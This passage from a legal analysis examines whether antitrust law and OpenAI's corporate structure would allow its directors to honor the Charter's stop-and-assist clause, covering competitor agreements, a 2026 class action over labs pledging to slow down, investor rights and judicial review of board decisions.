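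Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which labs test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, other developers pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once safeguards are adequate. Felstead thinks the scheme is easier to defend if each lab contracts separately with an independent auditor instead of agreeing directly with the other labs, though one lab's failure would still restrict the others. By the same reasoning, a lab that wanted a binding stop-and-assist promise would do better to make it to an independent safety body than to exchange promises with a competitor.

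The second half of the clause covers everything from sharing safety research to handing over staff and models. Courts normally judge research collaborations under the rule of reason, and federal law limits damages to the actual loss if the companies notify the government in advance. Even so, according to a report cited by the International Center for Law & Economics, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information about rivals copying their models' outputs but were still unsure how much of this was lawful. Telling a competitor about release dates or prices would be far riskier than sending it a paper on monitoring.

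A full merger would avoid the per se rule, because merger law requires a prediction about whether the deal may substantially lessen competition. OpenAI's 2019 announcement mentioned merging with a value-aligned organization. But regulators would have obvious grounds to block a merger between two of the leading AI companies. The government also reviews large deals before they close, and that review could take a large part of the two years that the clause gives as an example.

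EU competition law would matter too, because OpenAI sells its products in the EU. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield's *AI & Antitrust* (2021), an early study of the conflict between competition law and cooperation on AI, concentrates on the EU's rules. Those rules let companies defend a restrictive agreement if it promotes technical or economic progress and gives consumers a fair share of the benefit. The restriction must also be indispensable, and the agreement can't allow the companies to eliminate competition. OpenAI could argue that a safer route to AGI is progress, but it would have to explain why stopping alone would not have been enough.

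Public agreement among AI labs to slow down has already prompted an antitrust suit. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down together, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions filed a proposed class action, arguing that the companies had made an illegal pact that would reduce the value of those subscriptions. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported that the plaintiffs don't object to companies slowing down individually, which fits Felstead's distinction.

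The subscribers still have to prove an agreement existed. Public statements of support are fairly weak evidence, since several people can endorse an idea without promising each other anything. A written stop-and-assist agreement would give the next group of plaintiffs that proof, and antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

The companies have sought protection from antitrust law, with little success. Amodei asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Altman said that the work could begin without one. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC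 chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety rules and antitrust exemptions.

The states are no more eager to make antitrust exceptions. *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*, a law firm's alert, describes a joint filing in which states opposed exceptions for particular industries but favored the rule of reason for collaborations that do more than restrict competition. Under that approach, a joint safety project might survive antitrust review, but a bare promise to leave the market very likely would not. An attorney general who asks OpenAI to honor the clause would also be in an awkward position, since the same office enforces antitrust law.

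New federal guidance could help. According to DLA Piper (2026), the Justice Department and the FTC have asked for views on guidelines to replace the ones they withdrew, which had described "safety zones" for some collaborations. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Miller believes existing law already leaves labs more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute requiring developers to stop at specified levels of capability, because labs obeying a law wouldn't be conspiring. He thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon.

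Antitrust law therefore gives OpenAI's directors a good reason not to sign an agreement with the rival before lawyers and regulators have examined it. Directors can't loyally approve a contract that they know to be illegal, even to keep a promise in the Charter. But antitrust law gives them no reason to keep competing, because they can stop without making an agreement with the rival.

### Whether the PBC's directors could put investors second

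OpenAI PBC's directors could probably choose to stop racing, even though stopping would cost its investors a great deal. If that decision is a safety or security issue, the mission-only rule in the PBC's certificate makes the investors' losses legally irrelevant, so the directors could not cite them as a reason to refuse to stop.

OpenAI might reply that leaving the market is a business decision. The PBC's directors would then have to weigh stockholders' interests too. They could still decide to stop, because Delaware law protects an informed and disinterested balancing decision unless no person of "ordinary, sound judgment" would approve it. Whether this is a business decision matters more if they refuse to stop, since directors making a business decision may give the share price some weight.

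The investors could also respond by removing PBC directors, which takes a two-thirds vote, as Rob Wiblin, the host of 80,000 Hours' interview, explains. The Foundation would appoint the replacements, so investors could disrupt the board but not take control of it. A Foundation determined to step aside could keep appointing directors who agreed.

Microsoft is a more serious difficulty. The 2025 restructuring extended its rights to OpenAI's technology through 2032 and allowed it to develop commercial uses of AGI independently. If OpenAI stopped, Microsoft could keep using the technology it already had rights to, and the rival would still face a well-funded competitor. OpenAI can't cancel those rights by citing a promise that Microsoft never made. The directors could reasonably count this against stopping, because it makes stopping less likely to end the race.

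### The easiest and hardest decisions to review

A court would find it easiest to review a case in which the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee halts a model's release and the PBC releases it anyway because the rival is about to launch its own. The judge would have to decide only whether the committee ordered the halt and whether the company disobeyed. The committee's power comes from a contract as well as the California MOU. The judge could order OpenAI to withdraw the model without deciding what AGI is or who is close to building it.

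The hardest decision for a court to review would be an honest refusal to step aside. Suppose well-informed Foundation directors with no financial stake in the result conclude that humanity is safer with two leading labs than with one. To overrule them, a judge would have to predict how each lab would behave with a technology more powerful than any yet built, and find that only one choice was consistent with benefiting all of humanity. The directors could add that antitrust law is based on the presumption that competition is good for the public. A Delaware judge would almost certainly let their decision stand.
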